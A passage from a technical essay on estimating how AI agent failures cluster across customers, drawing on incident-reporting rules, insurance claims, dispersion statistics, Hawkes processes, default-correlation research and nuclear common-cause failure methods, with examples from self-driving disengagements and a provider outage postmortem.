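| Activity | Logs with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymous user identifiers |
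| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and access requirements | Actions attempted, information returned, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

If developers followed these recommendations, an analyst could group incidents by version and tool, and use the anonymous identifiers to tell customers apart. The proposed incident report does not include exposure because it is meant to explain a single incident. The complete logs would include exposure because they also cover sessions without incidents.

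When providers disclose what they found after investigating a fault, they tend to describe its cause. For instance, OpenAI's statement about the files that GPT-5.6 deleted identified the settings that the affected users had in common. But we can't calculate a rate from "a handful" of users without knowing how many others had granted the model full access.

Providers have reasons to keep the rest private. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. McGregor, who leads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, notes that companies need to catalogue their products' failures to improve the products, but the catalogue can be evidence in a lawsuit. Companies find it easier to cooperate on security, where an outside attacker is usually to blame. This may partly explain why vulnerability reports and demonstrations make up 59% of the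 Agent Incident Registry.

### Reports to governments

Governments could require providers to report incident data that they won't share voluntarily. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on the duty, with a template for the reports.

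The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 covers the same systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. Many agents may also fall outside it. For example, a general coding agent that deletes a customer's files is not obviously a high-risk system under the Act.

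A separate duty covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Ezell and colleagues describe a draft code of practice under which companies would report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. That analysis would normally have to identify the model version. Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI submitted a report that the Act may not have required. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

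Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's rules require companies to report illegal content, which has little to do with accidents involving AI agents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills then, but both states enacted them later that year.

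Records limited to serious incidents leave out many of the customers a shared failure affects. Suppose a faulty update makes agents at 1,000 businesses delete files, and one deletion in 200 does serious harm. Regulators would receive about five reports, possibly in several countries and over several weeks, and might not realise that the incidents had a common cause. They would also lack any measure of exposure. Santoro concluded in April 2026 that neither the EU's rules nor the reporting framework that the OECD was developing had solved this problem. Self-driving vehicles are the main exception, since regulators can compare crashes with miles driven.

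Wei and Heim use an example from aviation to show the value of combining reports. In US records of aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. Customer and provider reports of the same agent failure could complement each other similarly, because the customer knows the damage and the provider knows the agent's version. Wei and Heim also warn that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, since fear of fines discourages voluntary reports.

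In the United States, the standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026. McGregor proposed common data fields for incident reports there and distinguished changes in harm from changes in exposure. Another presentation, Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), suggested a mandatory federal repository, an anonymous reporting channel, and a database that would list AI systems before any incident occurred. The database comes closest to recording exposure, because it would include systems that never fail. These are only proposals so far, and they don't require anyone to supply exposure or version data.

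### Insurance claims

Insurers have an advantage over public registries because they know how many policies are in force on any given day. Each claim also has a date of loss, a date of report and a named policyholder. An insurer that recorded which models its policyholders used could compare claims from customers who shared a model with claims from customers who didn't. It would still not know how heavily each customer used their agents.

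The prospect of many claims from one model already affects what insurers will cover. Besides the exclusions and policy caps that Trout and colleagues describe, Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for approval to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. These restrictions also make claims data less complete. If a policy excludes losses from a provider's outage, customers have no reason to claim for them, so the most strongly correlated losses never enter the data and an estimate of ρ from the remaining claims would be too low.

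Claims are also rare. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 deployments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, and 1% of failures lead to a claim. The insurer would receive about seven claims a year. That is too few to show whether failures cluster, unless one event caused several of them. Several insurers could pool their claims if they agreed on how to record the model version and the cause.

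## How can clustering in time be turned into a correlation?

An analyst who knows how many deployments failed in each period can estimate ρ by rearranging the formula for the dispersion index. When each of n deployments is equally likely to fail and every pair has the same correlation, F = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so

ρ ≈ (F − 1)/(n − 1).

Suppose 10,000 deployments average 10 incidents a day, and the daily counts have a variance of 40. If failures were independent, the variance would be about 10, so F is about 4 and ρ is about 3/9,999, or 0.0003. On a day when one particular deployment fails, we would expect about 13 others to fail, rather than 10.

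The count should include each deployment at most once a day. If an agent that goes wrong usually tries again and causes three incidents, counting incidents gives an F of 3 even when deployments fail independently.

F can be calculated from the counts alone, but ρ also depends on n. An analyst who knows only that there are between 5,000 and 20,000 deployments can only narrow ρ to between 0.00015 and 0.0006. An insurer that covers the whole fleet can work with F directly, but it needs ρ to predict what would happen in a larger or smaller fleet.

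### How precise is the estimate?

With only a few periods, F can differ from 1 by chance. If failures are independent and there are T periods, (T − 1)F approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean T − 1 and variance 2(T − 1), so F has a mean of 1 and a standard error of √(2/(T − 1)). An F about two standard errors above 1 would be unlikely if failures were independent.

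| Counts over one year | T | Standard error of F | F that stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 365 | 0.07 | about 1.15 |
| Weekly | 52 | 0.20 | about 1.4 |
| Monthly | 12 | 0.43 | about 1.8 |

A weekly F of 1.4 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.00004 with 10,000 deployments, but 0.004 with 100. The same F can therefore reflect a correlation a hundred times larger when there are fewer deployments.

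This standard error is suited to testing whether failures are independent, but it can be far too small as a margin of error for F when rare shocks cause the clustering. Suppose again that an extra 100 of the 10,000 deployments fail on one day in a hundred. Most years would have between one and seven such days. F for the year would be about 3.6 with one shock and about 17 with seven, although the underlying risk is the same. About one year in 40 would have no shock, and F would then be close to 1.

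### What breaks the estimator

The formula treats each period's count as a new draw from the same distribution. If use of the agents grows, later periods have more failures, which adds to the variance. Suppose deployments grow steadily from 5,000 to 15,000 over a year, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. Daily failures rise from about 5 to about 15. That trend alone raises the daily F to 1.8 and the weekly F to 6.8. The trend affects the weekly F more because random variation partly cancels when seven days are added together, but the trend does not.

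A changing failure rate has the same effect. If the fleet stays at 10,000 but each agent's daily chance of failing drops steadily from 0.0015 to 0.0005, F rises by exactly as much as in the growth example.

A changing mix of customers is harder to notice because the number of deployments can stay constant. Suppose careless customers' agents fail eleven times as often as cautious customers' agents (0.0055 a day against 0.0005), and the careless share of the fleet rises from 5% to 15% over the year. The weekly F is then about 2.5. Permanent differences between customers don't raise F in this way. If the careless share stays at 10%, the fleet's total failures vary no more than they would if all customers were alike.

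The choice of window matters even without a trend. In the earlier example of four bad updates a year, each update caused an extra 100 failures in a single day, and the daily F was about 11. If the developer releases each update gradually, so that 10 extra deployments fail on each of ten days, the daily F is only about 1.9. Counting in ten-day blocks brings F back to about 10 if the blocks line up with the releases, but only to about 5 if each release is split across two blocks. For price changes on financial markets, Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, recommend a window long enough to contain most of the clustering but short enough to leave enough windows for a reliable variance. With agents, an analyst could calculate F for several window lengths. If F keeps rising as the window lengthens, that is a sign of slow changes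 or staged releases.

Record-keeping can also create clusters. Hardiman and Bouchaud describe trading data in which events that arrived at different times received the same timestamp, and these bundles appeared as real clustering in a fitted model. A daily incident count would show the same false clustering if a support team entered the weekend's incidents on Monday. Missing reports also distort F, usually by hiding correlation.

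### Adjusting for exposure and version

An analyst can deal with growth by comparing each count with the number expected for that period's exposure, instead of with the overall average. The usual method is a Poisson regression, in which the expected count μₜ is the exposure in period t multiplied by a failure rate, and the rate can depend on other recorded factors. The dispersion index becomes

F = Σ(yₜ − μₜ)²/μₜ ÷ (T − k),

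where yₜ is the observed count and k is the number of coefficients in the regression. In the growth example, μₜ rises with the fleet and F returns to about 1. The adjustment is only as good as the unit of exposure. If failures follow tool calls and the analyst adjusts for deployments, a surge in tool calls will still look like correlation.

The regression can also include the model version. This helps when a new version changes how often agents fail, but it can remove the correlation that the analyst wants to measure. Suppose a developer releases a version each month. Eleven of the year's versions cause 9 failures a day, and one bad version causes 21. The average is 10 a day, F is 2.1 and ρ is about 0.0001. If the regression has a separate rate for each version, it predicts 21 failures a day during the bad month, which matches the counts. F then falls to 1 and the estimate of ρ falls to zero,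 even though the customers' agents did fail together.

The F adjusted for version shows whether failures cluster for some reason other than version. The F adjusted only for exposure includes the effect of bad versions. An insurer wants this second figure because it doesn't know in advance which of next year's versions will be bad. Reporting both would show how much of the clustering comes from versions. A regression with a separate term for every day would remove all the correlation in the daily counts, whatever its source.

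An analyst can also treat the versions' failure rates as draws from a distribution and estimate how widely they vary. This keeps the correlation in the model, but the estimate's precision then depends on the number of versions, not the number of days. For example, observing one bad version in twelve is compatible with a long-run share of bad versions from under 1% to about 38%.

### Self-driving cars in California

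The closest available example with real exposure data comes from self-driving cars. Companies testing them on California's public roads must report each time a car leaves autonomous mode because the system or the safety driver judges it unsafe to continue. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, they fitted a Poisson regression to the monthly counts, using miles driven as the exposure and assuming a steady monthly change in the rate. The last column below gives 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors, which allow for overdispersion.

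| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | F | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

For a company with all 24 months of data, F has a standard error of about 0.3 if disengagements are independent. The figures for Cruise and Zoox are therefore within the range independence would produce, while those for Waymo and Pony AI are well above it.

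Accounting for overdispersion changed the conclusion about Waymo. A regression that assumes independence gave Waymo's monthly change a standard error of 0.011 on the log scale, which put the improvement on the edge of statistical significance. Pan and colleagues multiplied this standard error by √2.03 to get 0.016, which made the improvement statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the right response was to keep monitoring rather than to report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement.

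*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2021) had modelled the same disengagements car by car. It also adjusted for mileage, and its fitted curves suggested that both Waymo and Cruise were improving. The model assumes that a company's cars share one underlying rate of disengagements per mile, which changes smoothly over time. Unlike the monthly analysis, it does not obviously allow for single months that were bad for the whole fleet, so Waymo's improvement remains in doubt.

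An F of 2 or 3 can arise even if the cars shared no fault. Multiplying the standard errors allows for the extra variance but doesn't explain it, and Pan and colleagues suggest several ordinary explanations, such as changes in the fleet or in the mix of routes. If a company moved its cars from quiet suburbs to a city centre for two months, disengagements would cluster without any change to the software. The regression also assumes a steady trend, so if the rate fell quickly and then levelled off, the gap between the curve and the line would add to F. Pony AI averaged fewer than two disengagements a month, so one or two unusual months could account for much of its F. A company that told its safety drivers to be more cautious would also see more disengagements across the whole fleet.

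According to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a repository of AI reliability datasets, the public records give the date of each disengagement and identify the car. An analyst could therefore check whether a month with many disengagements came from many cars in the same week or from one car. But companies report mileage only by month, and researchers usually spread it evenly over the days. If the cars drove mostly on weekdays, daily counts would appear to cluster for that reason alone.

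### A hidden common factor

F shows how much failures cluster. Explaining the clustering requires a model of how it arises, and one possibility is that conditions change from day to day for every deployment at once. On each day, multiply every deployment's failure probability by the same random number Z, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of v. Once Z is fixed, the deployments fail independently. If the average count is m, then

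F ≈ 1 + m·v and ρ ≈ p·v.

In the opening example, m is 10 and F is 4, so v is 0.3. The shared risk typically rises or falls by about 55% (the square root of 0.3) from one day to the next. This percentage is easier to interpret than a ρ of 0.0003 and easier to apply elsewhere. A broader definition of failure that makes p ten times as large also makes ρ ten times as large, even though the shared conditions vary as before.

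Statisticians call a hidden factor of this kind frailty. Researchers have studied it closely in corporate defaults, where recessions and other shared conditions affect many firms. Das, Duffie and colleagues tested whether defaults cluster more than observed factors can explain in *Common Failings* (2007), using data on 2,770 American firms, 495 of which defaulted between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each firm's default rate each month from its financial health, its recent share returns, the interest rate on Treasury bills and stock market returns.

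They then divided the 26 years into periods in which the model expected the same number of defaults, instead of periods of equal length. A period with ten expected defaults could be short in a recession and long in a boom. If the observed factors explain all the clustering, the counts in these periods should have a variance equal to their mean. Dividing time this way adjusts for exposure and for everything else in the model.

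| Expected defaults per period | Periods | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.12 | 2.92 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.20 | 5.83 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.25 | 10.37 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.33 | 14.93 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.39 | 20.07 | 1.9 |

For every length of period, the variance was too large and the chi-squared test gave a probability below 0.001. The ratio also grew with the length of the period, which suggests that whatever was missing from the model lasted for some time. Consistent with this, periods with many defaults tended to follow one another.

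The observed factors nevertheless explained most of the clustering. To match what remained, Das and colleagues had to add a correlation of 1% to 4% between the firms, whereas earlier research that did not adjust for these factors had found 14% to 20%. These correlations are between hidden normal variables in a Gaussian copula, so they are not directly comparable with ρ. If each deployment has a one in a thousand chance of failing each day, a copula correlation of 4% corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.0005, which would still raise F to about 6.5 across 10,000 deployments.

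Das and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish a truly hidden factor from an observable one that they left out. They found one candidate, growth in industrial production. Adding it improved the model, but the excess clustering remained. Other researchers modified the test and disputed the result in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) added a hidden factor to the model. They found that models without one underestimated extreme losses on test portfolios by a factor of about ten, so even modest unexplained correlation can greatly affect extreme losses.

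The same test could work for agents if an analyst could estimate each deployment's failure rate from its version, tools, permissions and use. It would then show whether incidents cluster more than those factors explain. But a bank loses just as much from defaults that a recession explains as from unexplained ones, and an insurer loses just as much from agent failures that a bad model version explains. An analyst can use the test to look for unknown common causes, but its estimate leaves out the known ones.

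### Failures that trigger other failures

Contagion can also make failures cluster. The standard model for it is the Hawkes process, in which the failure rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate of spontaneous failures, the sum runs over all earlier failures, and φ describes how much each one raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio, b, now counted in failures instead of compromised agents. When b is below 1, the average failure rate is μ/(1 − b).

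Hardiman and Bouchaud show that b can be estimated from the mean and variance of the counts, provided that the window is much longer than the triggering takes:

b ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

With a mean of 10 and a variance of 40, b is 0.5. On this reading, five of the ten daily failures are spontaneous and the other five result from earlier ones. But the hidden-factor model fitted the same mean and variance without any failure causing another. Stopping failures from spreading would halve their number if b really is 0.5, but would achieve nothing if the cause is a hidden factor.

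In 2024, Fenglian Pan and colleagues (a different team from the one that analysed the California data) applied a related model to errors inside a simulated self-driving car. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* describes two modules that detected objects, one from camera images and the other from laser scans, and a third that combined their results to locate the objects. The researchers injected errors into the two detectors in seven 20-second scenarios with different weather. They modelled the third module's error rate as a baseline plus a contribution from each earlier detection error. This model predicted errors better than Poisson models that ignored the links between modules.

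In a follow-up, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 200-second simulations, each repeated 30 times. They fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. The triggering model did clearly better than the simpler ones when they injected errors only in bursts, but about as well when they injected errors throughout.

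The bursts weaken this evidence for triggering. Simulated snow, rain or fog disrupted both detectors during the same intervals, which is a common shock. The competing models had error rates that were either constant or followed a smooth curve, so those rates could not rise and fall with the weather. A hidden-factor model's error rate could have, but the comparison did not include such a model. The researchers knew that errors spread in their simulator because they had built the links and chosen when to inject the errors.

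Even there, the data did not label errors as original or propagated, so the method had to infer this. In a separate test, Pan, Zhang and colleagues showed how the choice of window affects that inference, using artificial data with a baseline rate of 0.5 and a triggering strength of 0.3. They recovered both values closely when they analysed 5,000 units of time as a single record. When they cut the record into 500 short pieces and ignored any triggering from one piece to the next, the estimated triggering strength fell to 0.25 and the baseline rose to 0.53, because the method counted some triggered errors as spontaneous.

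### Why event times often can't separate the two

A hidden factor can make one failure appear to cause the next. Das and colleagues explain that when a firm defaults, observers learn that hidden conditions are probably worse than they thought, so they should raise their estimate of every other firm's risk. Similarly, in the opening example, one deployment's failure raises the expected number of other failures from 10 to 13, whether it triggered them or only revealed a bad day.

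More detailed timing records don't necessarily help. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, constructed Hawkes processes with the same average rates and the same spectrum as models driven by a common signal. The spectrum contains all the information about how pairs of events are related in time, so no analysis of averages, variances and correlations can tell such models apart. They show that patterns among three events can distinguish them in principle, but this worked poorly in their simulations when the signals were weak.

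The difference can be small, as in the opening example, where daily counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 40. If Z follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for hidden factors, the counts have a skewness of 1.11. If triggering causes the clustering instead, and all of it happens within a day, the skewness is 1.26. Even for well-behaved data, skewness estimated from a year of daily counts has a standard error of about 0.13, so one year would not reliably distinguish the two explanations. A hidden factor with a slightly more lopsided distribution than the gamma would also match 1.26 exactly.

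Sudden changes in the failure rate are especially misleading. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, simulated 14 years of events whose rate occasionally shifted but which never triggered one another. The true branching ratio was therefore zero, but the fitted ratio stayed close to 1 for almost the whole period, which would mean that nearly every event was triggered by another. The usual checks of the model's fit did not reveal the mistake. New versions of an agent could easily cause the same kind of shift in its failure rate.

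*Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (Mohler, 2013) fits both explanations at once. It combines self-excitation, where one event triggers others, with a randomly varying background rate, which represents a hidden factor. Triggering keeps the rate high for a while after an event, whereas a hidden factor may drop again quickly. This difference helps separate the two only if the hidden factor changes quickly, but a faulty model version can stay in use for weeks.

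Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, had more success with short outbreaks, in which each event briefly triggers more than one other. The method uses the data to distinguish such an outbreak from a surge caused from outside. In simulations with only an outside surge, it wrongly reported an outbreak less than 1% of the time. But it relies on a value for the typical delay between an event and those it triggers, and a wrong value can make it mistake an outside surge for an outbreak. Doctors can often measure that delay for a disease, but for agents it could be seconds if one passes a bad output to another, or weeks if an attacker who succeeds against one customer tries the same method on others.

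Sornette also applied the method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. The reconstruction agreed with contact tracing, which had recorded who probably infected whom. To check a similar analysis of agents, researchers would need logs showing which agents had received output from a failed agent.

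## How can incidents that hit several customers be counted?

A daily count doesn't show whether 100 failures came from one bad update or from separate accidents at 100 customers. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. A plant may have several emergency pumps where one would be enough, so engineers need to know how often the pumps fail together. Because the pumps fail so rarely that a daily count would be almost all zeros, the engineers read the record of each failure, group failures with the same cause, and note how many components each event disabled.

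The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guides to common-cause failures. NUREG/CR-5485 (Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall, 1998) covers how to model them, and NUREG/CR-6268 (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007) covers how to code them from operating records. Under the coding guide, failures count as one common-cause event if at least two components failed or degraded, the failures were close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt, and a single cause reached the components through something they shared. Two pumps that break on the same day for unrelated reasons therefore count as two events. Two valves that stick a week apart can count as one event if the same wrong lubricant caused both failures.

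### The beta factor and the alpha factors

Suppose that plants with two pumps each record 40 events, of which 38 disabled one pump and two disabled both. That makes 42 pump failures, and four of them had a shared cause. The beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with other components, is 4/42, or 9.5%. If mₖ is the number of events that disabled exactly k components, the general estimate is

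β ≈ (2m₂ + 3m₃ + …) ÷ (m₁ + 2m₂ + 3m₃ + …).

If each pump fails to start one time in 1,000, a beta factor of 9.5% means both fail about 95 times in a million attempts, compared with once if their failures were independent.

With more than two components, the beta factor loses information. An event that disables two pumps out of four and an event that disables all four both add to β, although only the second leaves the plant without a pump. The alpha factors keep the sizes apart. Each αₖ is the share of events that strike exactly k components:

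αₖ ≈ mₖ ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …).

For the two-pump plants, α₁ is 0.95 and α₂ is 0.05. The beta factor is nearly twice α₂ because each shared event accounts for two failures.

Neither estimate requires exposure, which makes both attractive for agents. A provider that doesn't know how many tasks its customers ran could still work out that 5% of events hit more than one customer. But it would need exposure to work out how often events happen. The ratios are also wrong if customers are less likely to report isolated accidents than widespread ones.

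Field records have tended to give higher beta factors than designers assumed. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records on valves, detectors and other safety equipment for SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. They recommended beta factors of 10% to 20% for most types of equipment, while the checklist in the design standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for a pair of sensors or valves. The reviewers had to judge from maintenance notes whether failures had a common cause, so the exact figures are open to argument. Tunctürk and colleagues also assumed the beta factor for agents, varying it between 0 and 1, and nobody appears to have checked such values against field records.

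### A hundred events among a thousand customers

The same counting works for agents if customers take the place of pumps. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each with one deployment, and records 100 events in a year:

| Customers hit | Events | Share of events (α) | Customer failures | Pairs that failed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90% | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 8% | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 200 | 9,900 |
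| Total | 100 | 100% | 330 | 9,980 |

The provider could truthfully report that 90% of events affect a single customer, yet 240 of the 330 customer failures, or 73%, come from shared events. A customer whose agent has just failed would therefore be right to suspect that other customers are affected too.

This calculation of the daily ρ assumes that each event hits all its customers on one day. The 1,000 customers form 499,500 pairs, which makes about 182 million pair-days in a year. Both customers failed on 9,980 of these pair-days, or 55 in a million. Each customer fails with a probability p of about 0.0009 a day, so if customers failed independently, both would fail on less than one pair-day in a million. Subtracting this chance rate from the observed rate and dividing by p(1−p) gives a ρ of about 0.06.

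When failures are rare, there is a shortcut:

ρ ≈ Σk(k−1)mₖ ÷ [(n−1)·Σk·mₖ].

The number of days cancels out, so an analyst needs only the size of each event and the number of customers, n. The result is equivalent to the previous section's estimator, (F − 1)/(n − 1), with F equal to Σk²mₖ ÷ Σk·mₖ, or about 61. Steady growth in use inflates an F calculated from daily counts, but it does not change the sizes of events. However, this method requires someone to decide which failures belong to the same event.

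The beta factor β, here 0.73, is the chance that a failure was part of any shared event. The correlation ρ is much lower, at 0.06, because it is roughly the chance that one particular other customer failed in the same event, and even the largest events here hit only a tenth of the customers. The simplest nuclear model assumes that every shared cause disables every component, so using it here would put ρ at about 0.73, twelve times too high.

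The estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on two events, which supply 99% of the pairs that failed together. Without them, ρ falls to about 0.001 and F to 2.2, even though 98 of the 100 events remain. A short record could easily miss events of this size. If they arrive at random twice a year on average, a three-month record has a 61% chance of containing none, and a full-year record has a 14% chance.

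Even a year with two large events gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from 0.24 to 7.2 events a year, which would put ρ between 0.017 and 0.084 if everything else stayed fixed. This range also assumes that large events always hit a hundred customers. If one of the two had hit 500, ρ for the year would have been about 0.36. Recording more single-customer incidents would not reduce this uncertainty, because they carry no information about how large the rare events can get.

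Doubts about whether failures had one cause matter most for the same large events. The NRC's method allows an analyst to count an uncertain event in part. If there is a 50% chance that five failures had one cause, the analyst records half of a five-customer event and two and a half single-customer events. Doing this for all eight five-customer events would barely change ρ, but doing it for one of the hundred-customer events would lower ρ from 0.06 to 0.046. An analyst with limited time should therefore investigate the largest events first.

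If each of the two large events were spread over ten days, like the gradual releases in the previous section, the daily ρ would fall to about 0.006. The alpha and beta factors would stay the same, because they count events regardless of how long they last. This makes them the better summary for a provider that releases updates in stages.

An insurer may see only some of the customers. If it covers 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, an event that hits five customers has a 59% chance of missing its policyholders and a 33% chance of hitting exactly one. The other 8% of such events would hit two or more policyholders and so look shared. Events that hit 100 customers would still hit about ten policyholders each. Nuclear analysts have the same problem when they apply records from plants with four pumps to plants with two, and they adjust the event counts for the size of the group before combining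 them.

### Coupling factors and shocks

Engineers record the coupling factor separately from the root cause. If damp air corrodes the motors of two pumps, the damp air is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. Moving one pump to another room removes the coupling factor even if the first room stays damp.

NUREG/CR-6268 divides coupling factors into hardware, operation and environment. For agents, the model version and the tools are the nearest equivalent of hardware. Default permissions, copied prompts and update schedules belong to operation, and the cloud region or a wave of similar inputs belongs to environment. Separating cause from coupling is useful in practice because a customer usually can't correct the cause when it is a flaw in the model, but can often remove the coupling, for example by delaying an update or withdrawing full access.

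Coupling factors also determine which components to analyse together. The NRC describes a common-cause group as a set of components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause. These components usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. NRC staff and Idaho National Laboratory have discussed revising the guidance on how to define these groups and how to treat failures shared between reactor units, because uncertainty in such modelling can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures.

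The choice of group has a large effect on ρ in the example of 100 events. Suppose the two large events could reach only the 200 customers who use coding agents, while the other failures fall evenly on everyone. Then ρ is about 0.44 among those 200 customers and 0.001 among the other 800. An insurer that used the overall figure of 0.06 for everyone would hold too little money for the first group and too much for the second.

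The shock model describes how events of different sizes arise. Shocks arrive at random, and each exposed component then fails with the same probability q, independently of the others. Engineers often add ordinary independent failures and a rarer shock that disables every component. For agents, the exposed components are the deployments that share a coupling factor. If an update reaches 1,000 customers and gives each customer's agent a one in ten chance of failing, about 100 agents would fail. The developer can reduce the number exposed by releasing the update in stages, and customers can reduce q by restricting what their agents may do.

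A model with a single kind of shock does not fit the 100 events. The ten shared events hit 24 customers on average, which suggests a q of 0.024. With that q, nearly every shock would hit between 10 and 40 customers, so the model would almost never produce an event that hits five customers or a hundred. Its ρ would be about 0.017, less than a third of the figure calculated from the record. The analyst would need at least two kinds of shock, or a q that varies from one shock to the next.

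A weak shock can look like an isolated accident because it may hit only one customer. If a shock hits each of 1,000 deployments with probability q = 0.001, it has a 37% chance of hitting no customers, a 37% chance of hitting exactly one and a 26% chance of hitting more. Of the shocks that hit anyone, 58% therefore look isolated. Some of the provider's 90 single-customer events may have come from causes that could have hit any customer, so α₁ doesn't measure how many events had independent causes.

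A recent variant of the method includes causes in the estimate. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) describes its aim as more accurate risk modelling. For agents, it could mean separate alpha factors for model updates, tool failures and other causes. Suppose that 20 of the 100 events followed model updates, including both of the large ones. Then one in ten update-related events was large, and none of the others were. If the developer doubled the number of updates the next year, and update-related events doubled too, we would expect four large events. The pooled alpha factor of 2%, applied to all 120 events, would predict only 2.4. However, splitting the record by cause leaves even fewer large events in each part, so the separate estimates are less certain.

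### Comparing customers who share a feature

An analyst cannot tell an event's coupling factor from its size, but can look for one by checking whether two customers who share a model version, tool or cloud region fail together more often than two who do not.

Suppose that half of 1,000 customers run version A of a model and half run version B. Of the 500 customers on version A, 400 are in an eastern cloud region, and of the 500 on version B, 400 are in a western one. A fault in version A causes failures for one in five of that version's customers on the same day, 80 in the east and 20 in the west.

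A comparison by region alone would mislead the analyst. Of the pairs in the same region, 1.3% failed together, compared with 0.6% of pairs in different regions, so sharing a region appears to double the risk. Separating the pairs by both features removes the illusion:

| What the pair shares | Pairs | Failed together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and region | 169,500 | 3,350 | 2.0% |
| Version only | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2.0% |
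| Region only | 80,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 170,000 | 0 | 0% |

For customers on the same version, sharing a region makes no difference. The analyst can see this only because some customers on version A are in the west and some on version B are in the east. If every customer on A were in the east and every customer on B in the west, the pairs that share a version would be the same pairs that share a region, and no calculation could separate the two effects.

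The 4,950 pairs in the table that failed together all come from one event. If the analyst treated them as independent observations, almost any difference would look statistically certain. It is safer to resample whole events, much as Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources. A record with two large events then provides, in effect, two observations of what makes many customers fail together. One year's record may show clearly that version A was at fault on one day, yet provide little evidence about whether a shared version is usually the cause.

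Two customers who use agents heavily are more likely to have failures on the same day by chance. The analyst should therefore compare how often both customers have failures on the same day with how often their individual failure rates predict this would happen. Customers who adopt new versions early may also grant wider permissions, so comparing failure rates by version could partly measure these customers' habits. A provider can avoid this by choosing at random which customers receive a new version first. If failures then rise only among those customers, the new version is very probably responsible, and a week or two may be enough to find out.

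### Outages and serving faults at AI providers

Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for agent incidents. The nearest evidence is about service faults, in which a provider's servers return an error or a late or damaged reply. Service faults differ from faults in an agent's behaviour, such as deleting the wrong folder.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes service faults that changed what its models wrote. The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

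The share of users affected was larger than the share of requests because each user sent many requests. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But Anthropic's system tended to keep a user on the same server, which concentrated the bad replies on fewer people. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated how many users the bug reached and underestimated how badly it affected them.

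The first bug's effects can also be compared by platform, a feature that groups of customers shared. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Customers on both platforms were using the same model, so the model version can't explain the difference. The coupling factor was the route that requests took to the servers, which would not appear in a record that listed only "Claude Sonnet 4" for each complaint.

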